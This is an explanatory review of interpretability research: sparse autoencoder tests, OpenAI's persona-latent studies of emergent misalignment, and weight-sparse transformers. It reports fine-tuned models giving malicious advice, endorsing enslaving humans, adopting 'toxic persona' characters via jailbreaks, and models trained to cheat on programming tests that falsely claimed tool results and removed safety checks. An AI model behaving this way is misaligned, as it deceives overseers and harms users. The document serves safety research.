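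A more recent study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), makes this less worrying. It estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar one in another run, across several models, layers and designs. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

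They also offer an explanation for the unstable latents. If a feature fills a plane instead of a line, different runs can cover the same plane with different sets of directions, and so produce different latents. This weakens the objection that the latents are arbitrary. It still doesn't provide a complete list of features, which some safety researchers had wanted so that they could rule out a dangerous feature if it wasn't on the list.

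### Explanations of untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so good scores on it can't be evidence of learned concepts.

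Another language model explained 100 latents from each autoencoder. It then judged, from each explanation, whether the tokens highlighted in a passage were ones where the latent activates. In many settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared.

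This is probably because text is already full of simple, rare patterns. A random network preserves much of the difference between words, so an autoencoder can still find latents that respond to a single token, and these are very easy to explain. One difference was that, in trained models only, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

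The paper first circulated as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the new title is fairer. The result is stronger evidence against explanation scores than against autoencoders. It also supports OpenAI's decision to use several tests, although Heap and colleagues found that standard reconstruction measures often failed to distinguish trained from random networks too.

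### Comparison with simpler methods

These results don't show whether the latents are useful. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared latents with simpler methods on two practical tasks, detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards it. They used 500 concepts for each of four places in Gemma 2 models and generated 144 labelled training examples per concept.

The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall grade is their harmonic mean, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall grade zero.

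| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest such methods, beat the autoencoder latents at both tasks. It averages the activations on passages with the concept, subtracts the average on passages without it, and uses the result as a direction.

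Much of the failure at detection came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the best latent, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as counting words, but better selection did not improve steering. The detection result suggests that a suitable latent often existed, but its automatic label named the wrong concept or described it badly. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the limits of automatic explanation.

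Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied with a better way of labelling latents. They matched latents to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", discarded latents that seemed to have little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these worked almost as well as LoRA but not as well as prompting. They added that prompting has an unfair advantage because companies train these models to follow instructions.

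Their test is easier in one important way, because they chose the 50 latents that looked most promising, while Wu and colleagues started from a list of concepts and needed a latent for each. The reply shows that some latents steer well and that good labels help a lot, but not that an autoencoder will have a good latent for any given concept.

### Whether larger autoencoders are better

Karvonen and colleagues tested the effect of scale by training more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and grading them on eight measures. Larger autoencoders gave better reconstructions and had latents that were easier to explain, which agrees with OpenAI's results.

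But most designs got worse at isolating concepts as they grew. In one test, the researchers started with a classifier that was supposed to recognize professions but had also learned to rely on gender. They removed a small number of latents related to gender and checked whether the classifier got better at recognizing professions. With most designs, this worked less well in larger autoencoders, even when the researchers accounted for the same number of latents being a smaller share of the total. This is probably because concepts split into narrower pieces as autoencoders grow, so no small group of latents contains all of "gender". Absorption also got worse with size. Only the Matryoshka design generally got better at isolating concepts as it grew.

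This conflicts with OpenAI's finding that larger autoencoders were generally better, much of which is explained by the choice of tests. In OpenAI's probe test, one good latent is enough to score well, and a larger autoencoder has more candidates. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a few latents contain the whole concept and little else, which matters for removing a bias or a dangerous ability. Their largest new autoencoders had about 250 times fewer latents than OpenAI's GPT-4 one, and the Matryoshka advantage on the gender test disappeared on the smaller Pythia model, so extrapolating their results to GPT-4 is risky. Still, by March 2025 a laboratory had good reason to improve the autoencoder's design before paying to train a larger one.

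### What other researchers kept

Later research supports OpenAI's training method more than the hope that scale would make the latents cleaner. Three of the seven designs in that comparison use TopK or descend from it. One of them, BatchTopK, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary by token while the average stays fixed, as Gao and colleagues had wanted. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed activations best, the original TopK came second, and the L1 design came last. The critical studies by Heap and colleagues and by Paulo and Belrose both used TopK. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies TopK outside language, to a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity.

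Autoencoders also don't need labelled examples, an advantage that the comparisons with simpler methods don't measure. A probe or a difference in means does need them, so somebody must already have thought of the concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the two approaches could complement each other. A probe is the better choice for detecting a known concept, such as whether a prompt is about baseball. But a researcher trying to find out why a model has started behaving strangely may not know what to label, and an autoencoder can at least supply candidates. OpenAI's researchers used autoencoders for that kind of search in 2025.

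The candidates still need checking by other means. Absorption can hide some of a concept's occurrences, another run might produce different latents, and the automatic labels may be wrong. These faults are tolerable when generating hypotheses, but not when certifying that a model has no deceptive tendencies.

### Google DeepMind changes direction

Google DeepMind had invested heavily in autoencoders, and much of the outside testing used its Gemma Scope suite. In March 2025 its interpretability team also reported negative results on practical tasks. Ordinary linear probes were better at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, one of those tasks, than probes that used autoencoder latents. The team then gave research on improving autoencoders a lower priority.

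The task tested autoencoders where they are weakest, because researchers knew in advance what they were looking for. But monitoring for known dangers is also one of the main uses a company would have for them, and OpenAI had named monitoring as a near-term goal in June 2024. In late 2025 the DeepMind team moved to what it called "pragmatic" interpretability. It would start from a concrete safety problem and use whatever method worked best, including very simple ones, rather than try to reverse-engineer a whole model.

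DeepMind's decision shows that a laboratory can scale back this research because of its results, without the breakup of a safety team. If OpenAI never trained a successor to its GPT-4 autoencoder, the 2024 departures could explain why, but so could the growing doubts about the method. Both could have contributed, since a project with disappointing results is easier to cut when its senior defenders have left.

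Timing helps a little in telling the explanations apart. In June 2024 OpenAI's researchers knew their autoencoder's weaknesses but still expected scale to help. The absorption paper came out that September, and most of the other critical results came out between January and March 2025. Doubts raised by outside tests could explain a decision in 2025 not to train a larger autoencoder, but not one made in the summer of 2024.

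## Finding causes of misaligned behaviour with sparse autoencoders, 2025

Three months after Google DeepMind made autoencoder research a lower priority, OpenAI published a paper that used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause of emergent misalignment. This is a safety problem in which a model trained on bad examples in one narrow area starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

Betley and colleagues had discovered this earlier in 2025 in GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. They fine-tuned it (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. Its answers then included malicious advice on topics other than programming and arguments for enslaving humans.

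Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training data other than insecure code could also cause emergent misalignment. They had GPT-4o write questions in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any area made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct ones did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives an example from a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model's first suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

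The researchers measured the effect by giving each model 44 unrelated prompts and having GPT-4o grade how evil the answers were, from 1 to 5. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers graded 4 or 5. They generated a new answer whenever one was garbled, off-topic, a refusal or plainly satirical, and checked some of the high-scoring answers by hand.

Misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers more than others, to train the reasoning model o3-mini to give wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so they suspected that the training was drawing on something the model already contained. The model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned answering as a "bad boy persona" or as "AntiGPT", which hinted at what that might be.

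### Comparing GPT-4o before and after

Two people from OpenAI's earlier interpretability projects had central roles. Tom Dupré la Tour, a core contributor to the June 2024 paper, designed the method for comparing models. Dan Mossing, who had worked on the 2023 neuron explanations, managed the research team.

The researchers used a TopK autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, which has had no chat training. They expected the features that matter for generalization to form before chat training. They then searched in two steps, starting with the test that needed less computation.

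The researchers first ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts and averaged each latent's activation over all the tokens, excluding the fixed instructions at the start of the conversation. They then subtracted each latent's average before fine-tuning from its average afterwards. They ranked the latents by their average change across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000. Each latent's number is its rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

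A latent can become more active without causing anything, so the next step was steering:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

*h* is the residual stream at one token, *d* is the latent's decoder direction, and α sets the strength. The researchers added each of the 1,000 directions to the original GPT-4o at every token and graded the answers. For the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths and used the highest that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. They studied the ten strongest latents in detail, and also subtracted these directions from the misaligned models to see whether the models' behaviour improved.

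The researchers measured each latent's effect before working out what it responds to, unlike in the 2023 project. To work out what the latents respond to, they relied partly on the 2023 explanation method and OpenAI's o3 model.

### The toxic persona latent

Latent #10 had the strongest effect. In ordinary web text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a fictional villain or a Nazi pilot joking about shooting at a crowd. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation separated these "persona jailbreaks" from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent.

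Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. The steered model's answer to a prompt offering a single wish was control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the direction reduced misalignment in the misaligned models, almost completely in the one trained on insecure code but less in the one trained on bad legal advice. At strengths high enough to cause misalignment, some steered answers were incoherent or stopped abruptly, and OpenAI called the technique a "blunt instrument".

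Most of the other nine latents concern sarcasm or fiction, and they cause different kinds of bad behaviour. The toxic persona latent makes the model recommend more illegal acts without reducing its accuracy, while one of the sarcasm latents does reduce accuracy. Models trained on obviously wrong advice have more active sarcasm latents and give more absurd answers. No single latent reproduces the full pattern of bad behaviour in any fine-tuned model, so the toxic persona latent can't fully explain the misalignment.

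Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice rewards the model for acting like a character who gives bad advice, and it picks up that character's other habits too. They tested part of this by steering the original GPT-4o with latent #10 and measuring how well it predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on all the bad-advice datasets and got worse on almost all the good-advice ones. Strengthening the bad-advice character therefore directly improves performance on the training task.

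That doesn't explain why a model becomes broadly misaligned instead of just learning to give bad car advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) compared broad and narrow misalignment in a model and found that the broad version fits the training data better and survives disturbances better. If so, broad misalignment is easier to learn.

### Use as a warning sign

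The increase in latent #10 separated all the misaligned models from all the well-behaved ones among the fine-tuned models Wang and colleagues compared. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had chosen the latent using many of the same models.

The researchers also trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. Misalignment first appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad, but latent #10 was already clearly more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. The latent could therefore help a company notice that a dataset contains bad examples. The result is weaker evidence that the latent can forecast a model's behaviour, because the models trained on 5% bad data did not become misaligned, and the score rose only in separate models trained on more bad data.

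A better example comes from GPT-4o models that the researchers trained to cheat on programming tests. These also scored zero for misalignment, but latent #10 was more active in them than in models trained not to cheat. In this case there was misbehaviour to warn about, since on separate tests the cheating models were more likely to claim results from tools they couldn't use and to remove safety checks. However, steering with latent #10 did not increase the deception about tools, so the latent may have been a symptom of that behaviour rather than its cause.

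A real warning system would often have to work without prompts designed to reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues tried ranking the latents with 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100, so a person reading down the list would have found them. But two of the ten strongest latents fell outside the top 1,000, and the steering step still needed a known behaviour to grade.

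Latent #10 also missed some misaligned behaviour. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, even good ones, the model soon became slightly incoherent and gave some misaligned answers, but the latent was not very active. They think this is a different problem, because the misaligned answers were less malicious and almost disappeared when they excluded the more incoherent models.

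The researchers acknowledge in the paper how easy this investigation was. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, could produce it at will and had a model that could grade it. They also compared two models separated by a short round of training, so the autoencoder still fitted both.

### Restoring the model with good examples

The misalignment was easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 pieces of insecure code and trained it again on secure code. OpenAI's announcement says the misalignment score fell to 0% after 30 steps of four examples each, or 120 examples. The paper's main text also gives 120 examples but says 35 steps, which would be 140 at four per step, and one of its tables gives 200 examples. By any of these counts, the retraining needed a few percent as many examples as the original fine-tuning.

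Retraining on good health advice worked almost as well, leaving a score of 0.5% after 35 steps, although the advice has nothing to do with code. On a wider set of 179 prompts, some bad behaviours had still not returned to their normal level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona latent remained somewhat raised.

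None of this retraining used the autoencoder, so a company that knew its model had become misaligned in this way could repair it without understanding the cause. The autoencoder would be more useful for detecting the problem, or for checking whether the repair had only hidden it.

### Latents that became less active

OpenAI published two follow-ups in December 2025. One, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looks at the 1,000 latents whose activations fell most after training on bad advice. Several of these latents respond to explanations, advice or the beginning of an answer.

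The latent whose activation fell most was the best at restoring good behaviour. Adding its direction brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, whereas the other latents that restored good behaviour increased incoherence. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and OpenAI called it the "assistant persona" latent. Subtracting many of these restoring latents from the original model did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective and the toxic persona latent as actively driving misalignment. In this account, training on bad advice weakens the model's usual character and strengthens a worse one.

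### Estimating causes with attribution

The other follow-up changed how the researchers choose latents to test. Ranking latents by how much their activity changes requires two closely related models, only one of which has the problem. It can also miss the latents that cause the bad behaviour, because those need not change the most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead took a single misaligned model and found prompts that it sometimes answered well and sometimes badly.

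They wanted to know how much less likely a bad answer would be if one latent's direction had only its usual strength in the prompt. The exact way to find out is to make that change, run the model again, and see how much the loss, *L*, rises. The loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, so a higher loss means a less likely answer. Repeating this for about 2 million latents would cost far too much, so they estimated the rise with a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line:

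δ = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. This example uses invented numbers and a residual stream with only two dimensions:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Activations at one token of the prompt | (3, 4) |
| *ā* | Average activations over many prompts | (1, 0.5) |
| *d* | The latent's decoder direction, with length 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
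| *g* | Gradient for the bad answer: how fast its loss changes as each activation rises | (−0.1, −0.05) |
| *g*′ | The same for the good answer | (0.05, 0) |
| δ | Attribution: the estimated rise in loss if the direction returns to its average strength | To be calculated |

The difference between *a* and *ā* is (2, 3.5). Its component along the latent's direction is 2 × 0.6 + 3.5 × 0.8 = 4, so the direction is 4 units stronger than average. For the bad answer, *g* · *d* is −0.06 − 0.04 = −0.10, so each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.10. The attribution is therefore 0.10 × 4 = 0.40. Returning the direction to its average strength would multiply the bad answer's probability by about e^(−0.40), or 0.67, reducing it by about a third.

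For the good answer, *g*′ · *d* is 0.03 and the attribution is −0.12, so the same change would make the good answer about 13% more likely. The difference between the two attributions, 0.40 − (−0.12) = 0.52, estimates how much the latent raises the likelihood of the bad answer relative to the good one. The researchers averaged this difference over all tokens in a prompt and over many pairs of answers, then ranked the latents by it.

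Taking the difference removes latents that are active for irrelevant reasons. For example, a latent for medical vocabulary might be 10 units above average but lower the loss of both answers by 0.01 per unit. Its attribution is 0.10 for each answer, so the difference is zero. The method also ignores a latent that could have a large effect but is only at its average level in the prompt, since such a latent can't have caused that answer.

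The straight-line approximation is inaccurate where the gradient changes quickly. Suppose the loss falls from 2 to 1 as a direction's strength rises from 1 to 3, then stays flat up to 5. At a strength of 5, the gradient is zero and so is the attribution, although returning the strength to 1 would raise the loss by 1. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention more accurate methods that use gradients at several points between the two strengths, but they kept the simple version and tested the directions it selected by steering.

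They also simplified the autoencoder, treating it mainly as a list of directions to try. The formula uses each latent's decoder direction but ignores the encoder and the rule that decides which latents are active. A latent can therefore have a high attribution on a token where the autoencoder would have set it to zero.

### Two case studies and one provocative latent

In the first case, a model trained to give inaccurate health information had become broadly misaligned. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts and selected the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution. The words most closely associated with these latents included "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hacker".

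The second case was a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, which is closer to an everyday chatbot problem than plans to rob a bank are. The researchers used 148 pairs for this case.

In both cases they compared the top 100 latents by attribution with the top 100 by change in activation. They steered the misaligned model away from the bad behaviour and a separate, well-behaved model towards it. GPT-5 graded the answers in the misalignment case. The attribution list contained more latents that worked in each direction, and their average effect was larger. This didn't surprise the researchers, since only attribution selects latents for their estimated effect on the answers.

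The researchers were surprised that the same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. It also steered the well-behaved model towards each behaviour more strongly than any other latent on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

These figures are almost certainly percentage points. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't specify, but they write that the separate model in the first case had no misaligned behaviour, and a 53% relative increase from zero would still be zero. The June paper also plotted absolute changes. The 40% is probably on the same scale, though they don't give the starting rate for undesirable validation. Both figures measure the effect of artificially strengthening the latent in another model, not how much of the original problem the latent caused.

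GPT-5 described the text that most activates this latent as long political argument, and the steered answers as provocative and aggressive, often with violent or extreme language. The researchers called it the "provocative" latent. The two behaviours may share a cause inside the model. Alternatively, the latent may make answers extreme in general, and extreme answers fail both tests. Steering alone can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers could check by removing the latent from each misaligned model and seeing whether the answers become less harmful while staying equally forceful.

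Attribution also needs labelled examples, which training an autoencoder does not, because somebody has to sort the model's answers into good and bad first. The behaviour must be common enough to appear in a reasonable number of samples. A researcher could use the same pairs of answers to calculate a difference in means, the simple method that beat autoencoder latents in AxBench. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared two ways of choosing latents, but did not compare latents with a difference in means.

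### Replications on open models

Outside researchers can't run GPT-4o's autoencoder, but several groups have repeated the June search on open models. Arditi and Chen found similar persona latents in Llama and Qwen models in 2025. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the search to four models and chose 126 latents whose activity had changed and whose descriptions sounded relevant. Steering with 25 of them caused misalignment. The highest misalignment rates, with no more than 10% of answers incoherent when steering, were:

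| Model | Strongest latent | Steering | Fine-tuning on bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 25% |

The Gemma 3 latent closely resembles OpenAI's toxic persona. The others show that the direction with the largest effect need not represent an evil character. As a control, the researchers steered three of the models with latents picked at random from those that had changed most. These almost never caused coherent misalignment. They averaged 0.2% or less at their most effective steering strengths, compared with 2–5% for the latents chosen by description, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing a model's activations.

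Vetter and colleagues found no relationship between how much a latent's activation changed and how well it steered the model, which supports OpenAI's reason for moving to attribution. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment by stopping certain latents from changing during fine-tuning. Their results also support OpenAI's reason, because latents chosen only by their change in activation worked less well than latents that had also passed steering tests.

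Their method shows how far a small set of latents can go. They found 20 in Llama 3.1 8B and added a penalty to the training loss whenever one moved in the harmful direction:

penalty = λ × (the latent's harmful change from the original model)²

Changes in the other direction are not penalised, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Across six kinds of bad training data, one setting cut misalignment by 93% on average, while the model still learned the narrow bad behaviour almost as well. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The 20 latents came from a model trained on bad financial advice, so they evidently matter for other subjects.

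With longer training, however, the misalignment gradually came back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the model's activations at the penalized layer with those of the original model while it was generating text, and the misalignment disappeared. The harmful signal was therefore still passing through that layer, by some route other than the 20 latents. A new search found more latents there that could steer the model. Controlling a short list of features may therefore not be enough to make a model safe, because training can produce substitutes. A latent can also be a cause of misalignment without being necessary for it.

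### Doubts about the tests and the explanation

Language models do much of the judging in this research. Vetter and colleagues cite a 2026 position paper by Gupta and others that criticizes the standard test for emergent misalignment as unrealistic and sensitive to its design. Their own version has only eight questions, and an answer counts as misaligned if another model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. To support this method, they cite an earlier study with the same kind of judge, in which two people agreed with its verdicts 91% and 93% of the time. That agreement makes gross grading errors unlikely, but it doesn't address the criticism that the test is unrealistic.

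The training data is artificial as well. Vetter and colleagues, like OpenAI, could not produce coherent misalignment with text written by people, even when they chose web documents that strongly activated the harmful latents. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, misalignment reached 10% in Gemma 3. They don't know whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style made the difference, so it is still hard to say how often ordinary training data would cause misalignment.

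*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes a rival explanation, in which the model loses some of its ability to play distinct, consistent characters instead of switching to a bad one. The paper tests this by having models answer a questionnaire about morality in different roles. The two explanations may overlap, since OpenAI also found that the ordinary assistant character became weaker. But a model that can no longer keep its characters apart would need a different fix from one that has adopted a bad character.

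The existence of a harmful direction is better supported, because other methods find one too. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) used a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns from two models at once, and found a latent that can be used to cause or suppress misalignment, though it is less effective at suppressing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small group of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning. This is better evidence that the directions predate the fine-tuning than finding them in a model that is already misaligned.

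In work that Wang and colleagues describe as concurrent with their own, Soligo, Turner and others used the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers instead of an autoencoder. Adding this direction made a well-behaved model misaligned, and removing it reduced misalignment in many different models. For controlling a known behaviour, the simpler method can therefore do much the same job as the toxic persona latent. The autoencoder supplied separate directions with readable meanings, including sarcasm and understatement, which a single average would have blended together. Wang and colleagues say it also got them to an answer faster than simpler methods did, but they report no direct comparison.

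## Training models with few connections, from late 2025

A sparse autoencoder can list the features that are active at one point in a model, but it doesn't show how the model computes one feature from another. On 13 November 2025 OpenAI published a project that addressed this problem by training new models instead of interpreting existing ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are exactly zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Leo Gao, who led the work, was also first author on the 2024 autoencoder paper.

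Other researchers had built circuits out of autoencoder latents, but these circuits had thousands of units and hundreds of thousands of connections. Some had turned to transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input using a few active units at a time. But transcoders' errors compound from one layer to the next, according to a listener's notes on Gao's talk about the paper.

Gao's short post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* compares the new approach with autoencoders. An autoencoder makes each feature active only occasionally, but that feature may still influence thousands of others. Zeroing weights limits the connections themselves. Gao calls this a straightforward way to guarantee sparse interactions, but one with a "terrible cost" in training. Gao sees the need to train a special model as a drawback to put up with, not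 the purpose of the project.

### Removing weights at every training step

The models have nearly the same design as GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions. OpenAI trained them to predict the next token of Python code generated by GPT-4 and GPT-4o base models. The training data contained 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple code and 25 billion tokens of more varied code.

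Training uses the ordinary next-token loss and a standard optimizer, AdamW, which adjusts every weight a little at each step. The researchers then add one operation. In each weight matrix, they keep a fixed number of weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. This is much like the TopK rule from the 2024 autoencoder, applied to weights instead of latents. Here is one step for an invented matrix with four weights, two of which may survive:

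| Weight | Before the step | After AdamW | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| D | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

Weight C replaces weight B. A weight at zero can become nonzero again because AdamW still calculates an update for it, but a single update has to make it larger in magnitude than the smallest weight that would otherwise be kept.

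The researchers begin with every weight in use and gradually reduce the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. The limit also applies to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. The researchers exempt a table that scores each possible next token based only on the current token. This table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs. The researchers also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at various points in each layer.

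The limit applies to the number of nonzero weights, so the researchers can widen a model without adding connections. A wider model has more neurons, which reduces the need for one neuron to serve several functions.

### Pruning a model down to one task

Even a sparse model contains much more than any single behaviour needs. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, and in another, it has to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two.

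For each task, the researchers look for the smallest circuit that still performs well. They define a circuit's nodes as single neurons, single attention channels, and single places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one dimension of the stream and writes to another therefore counts as three nodes and two edges.

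The pruning method gives every node a switch. Switching a node off freezes its activation at the average over the training data. The method then adjusts the switches to reduce this quantity, while the model's weights stay fixed:

pruning loss = task loss + *c* × number of nodes switched on

With *c* = 0.0001, the researchers' starting value, removing ten nodes is worthwhile if it raises the task loss by less than 0.001. A switch is either on or off, so it has no slope for the optimizer to use, and the researchers substitute the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. Afterwards they search for the number of nodes that just reaches the target loss, normally 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% (e^(−0.15)) for the right token.

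Good results took a lot of tuning, with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. The researchers also rescaled the pruned model's output scores, and they weren't sure whether this was principled.

### The circuit that closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The model's circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the training code, the opening mark usually follows a bracket, and the model reads the two characters as one token. The main parts do the following:

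| Part | Job |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings | Write the opening mark to the residual stream, with single and double marks in different dimensions |
| "Quote detector" neuron, layer 0 | Gives a positive value for either kind of opening mark |
| "Quote type classifier" neuron, layer 0 | Gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark |
| Key channel of an attention head, layer 10 | Reads the detector, so that the head can find the opening mark |
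| Query channel of the same head | Stays at a constant positive value on the last token |
| Value channel of the same head | Reads the classifier, so that the head copies the type of mark |
| Output of the head | Carries the type to the last token and raises the score of the matching closing mark |

An attention head multiplies the last token's query by the key of every token so far, including the last, and converts the results into shares that add up to 1. It then sums the tokens' values, weighted by those shares. Suppose the text is `print("hello`, which splits into the tokens `print`, `("` and `hello`. With invented numbers, the query is 1 and the keys are 0, 4 and 0. The shares are then about 2%, 96% and 2%, because e⁴ is about 55 and e⁰ is 1. If the classifier gives the double quotation mark a value of 1 and the other tokens 0, the head outputs 0.96 and the model closes the string with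 a double mark. A single mark would have a value of −1, so the head would output −0.96.

To check the description, Gao and colleagues fixed the query at a constant across all the training data, which raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as removing the query did. They also found that, on ordinary code, the head's output channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They acknowledge that they picked this channel because it was so clean, and that others are not as clean.

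The circuit's two central neurons and two central attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 presumably serve other behaviours. Because 41 is still a small number, the researchers hope that someone could discover a circuit like this by reading the weights, without having a task in mind. That would be closer to the original aim of finding out what a model does without knowing what to look for.

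### Testing whether the circuits do the work

A readable circuit could still be irrelevant to how the model behaves, so the researchers tested whether each circuit was sufficient and necessary for its task. When they froze every node outside the circuit at its average value, the model could still do the task, so the circuit was sufficient. When they froze only the nodes in the circuit, performance collapsed, so it was also necessary.

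The researchers then pruned a dense model that predicted code about as well as a sparse one. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given task loss. Measuring size by the number of edges, or connections between nodes, gives the sparse model some advantage, because a dense model connects nearly all the nodes it can. But the measure is still reasonable, because a circuit with fewer edges gives a person less to read.

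The best evidence that the researchers understood a circuit is that they used their explanation of the bracket task to predict the model's mistakes. The model computes a list's nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. A later attention head compares this average with a threshold and makes the model output two closing brackets if the average is above it.

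Because the model counts opening brackets by averaging over tokens, its count falls as a list gets longer. If each opening bracket contributes 1, a nested list with two of them among 10 tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with one among 10 averages 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.05, below that of the flat list. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did, even before pruning. Adding a comment with unmatched brackets made it mistake a flat list for a nested one. Long nested lists also misled dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

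This explanation is less complete than the one for quotation marks. It covers six channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network, and leaves out another 59 units with 1,217 edges. For the task with sets and strings, the researchers describe two steps: one head attaches the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to look up the type. They chose all three circuits because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

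### Readability against capability

Removing more weights from a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. The wider model has more possible places for its connections, and each neuron has fewer connections.

This is more encouraging than some autoencoder results, in which most designs got worse at isolating concepts as they grew, but it has held only over a limited range. Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They also found that longer training usually made the predictions better and the circuits larger, so training such a model as thoroughly as commercial models are trained might lose some of the benefit.

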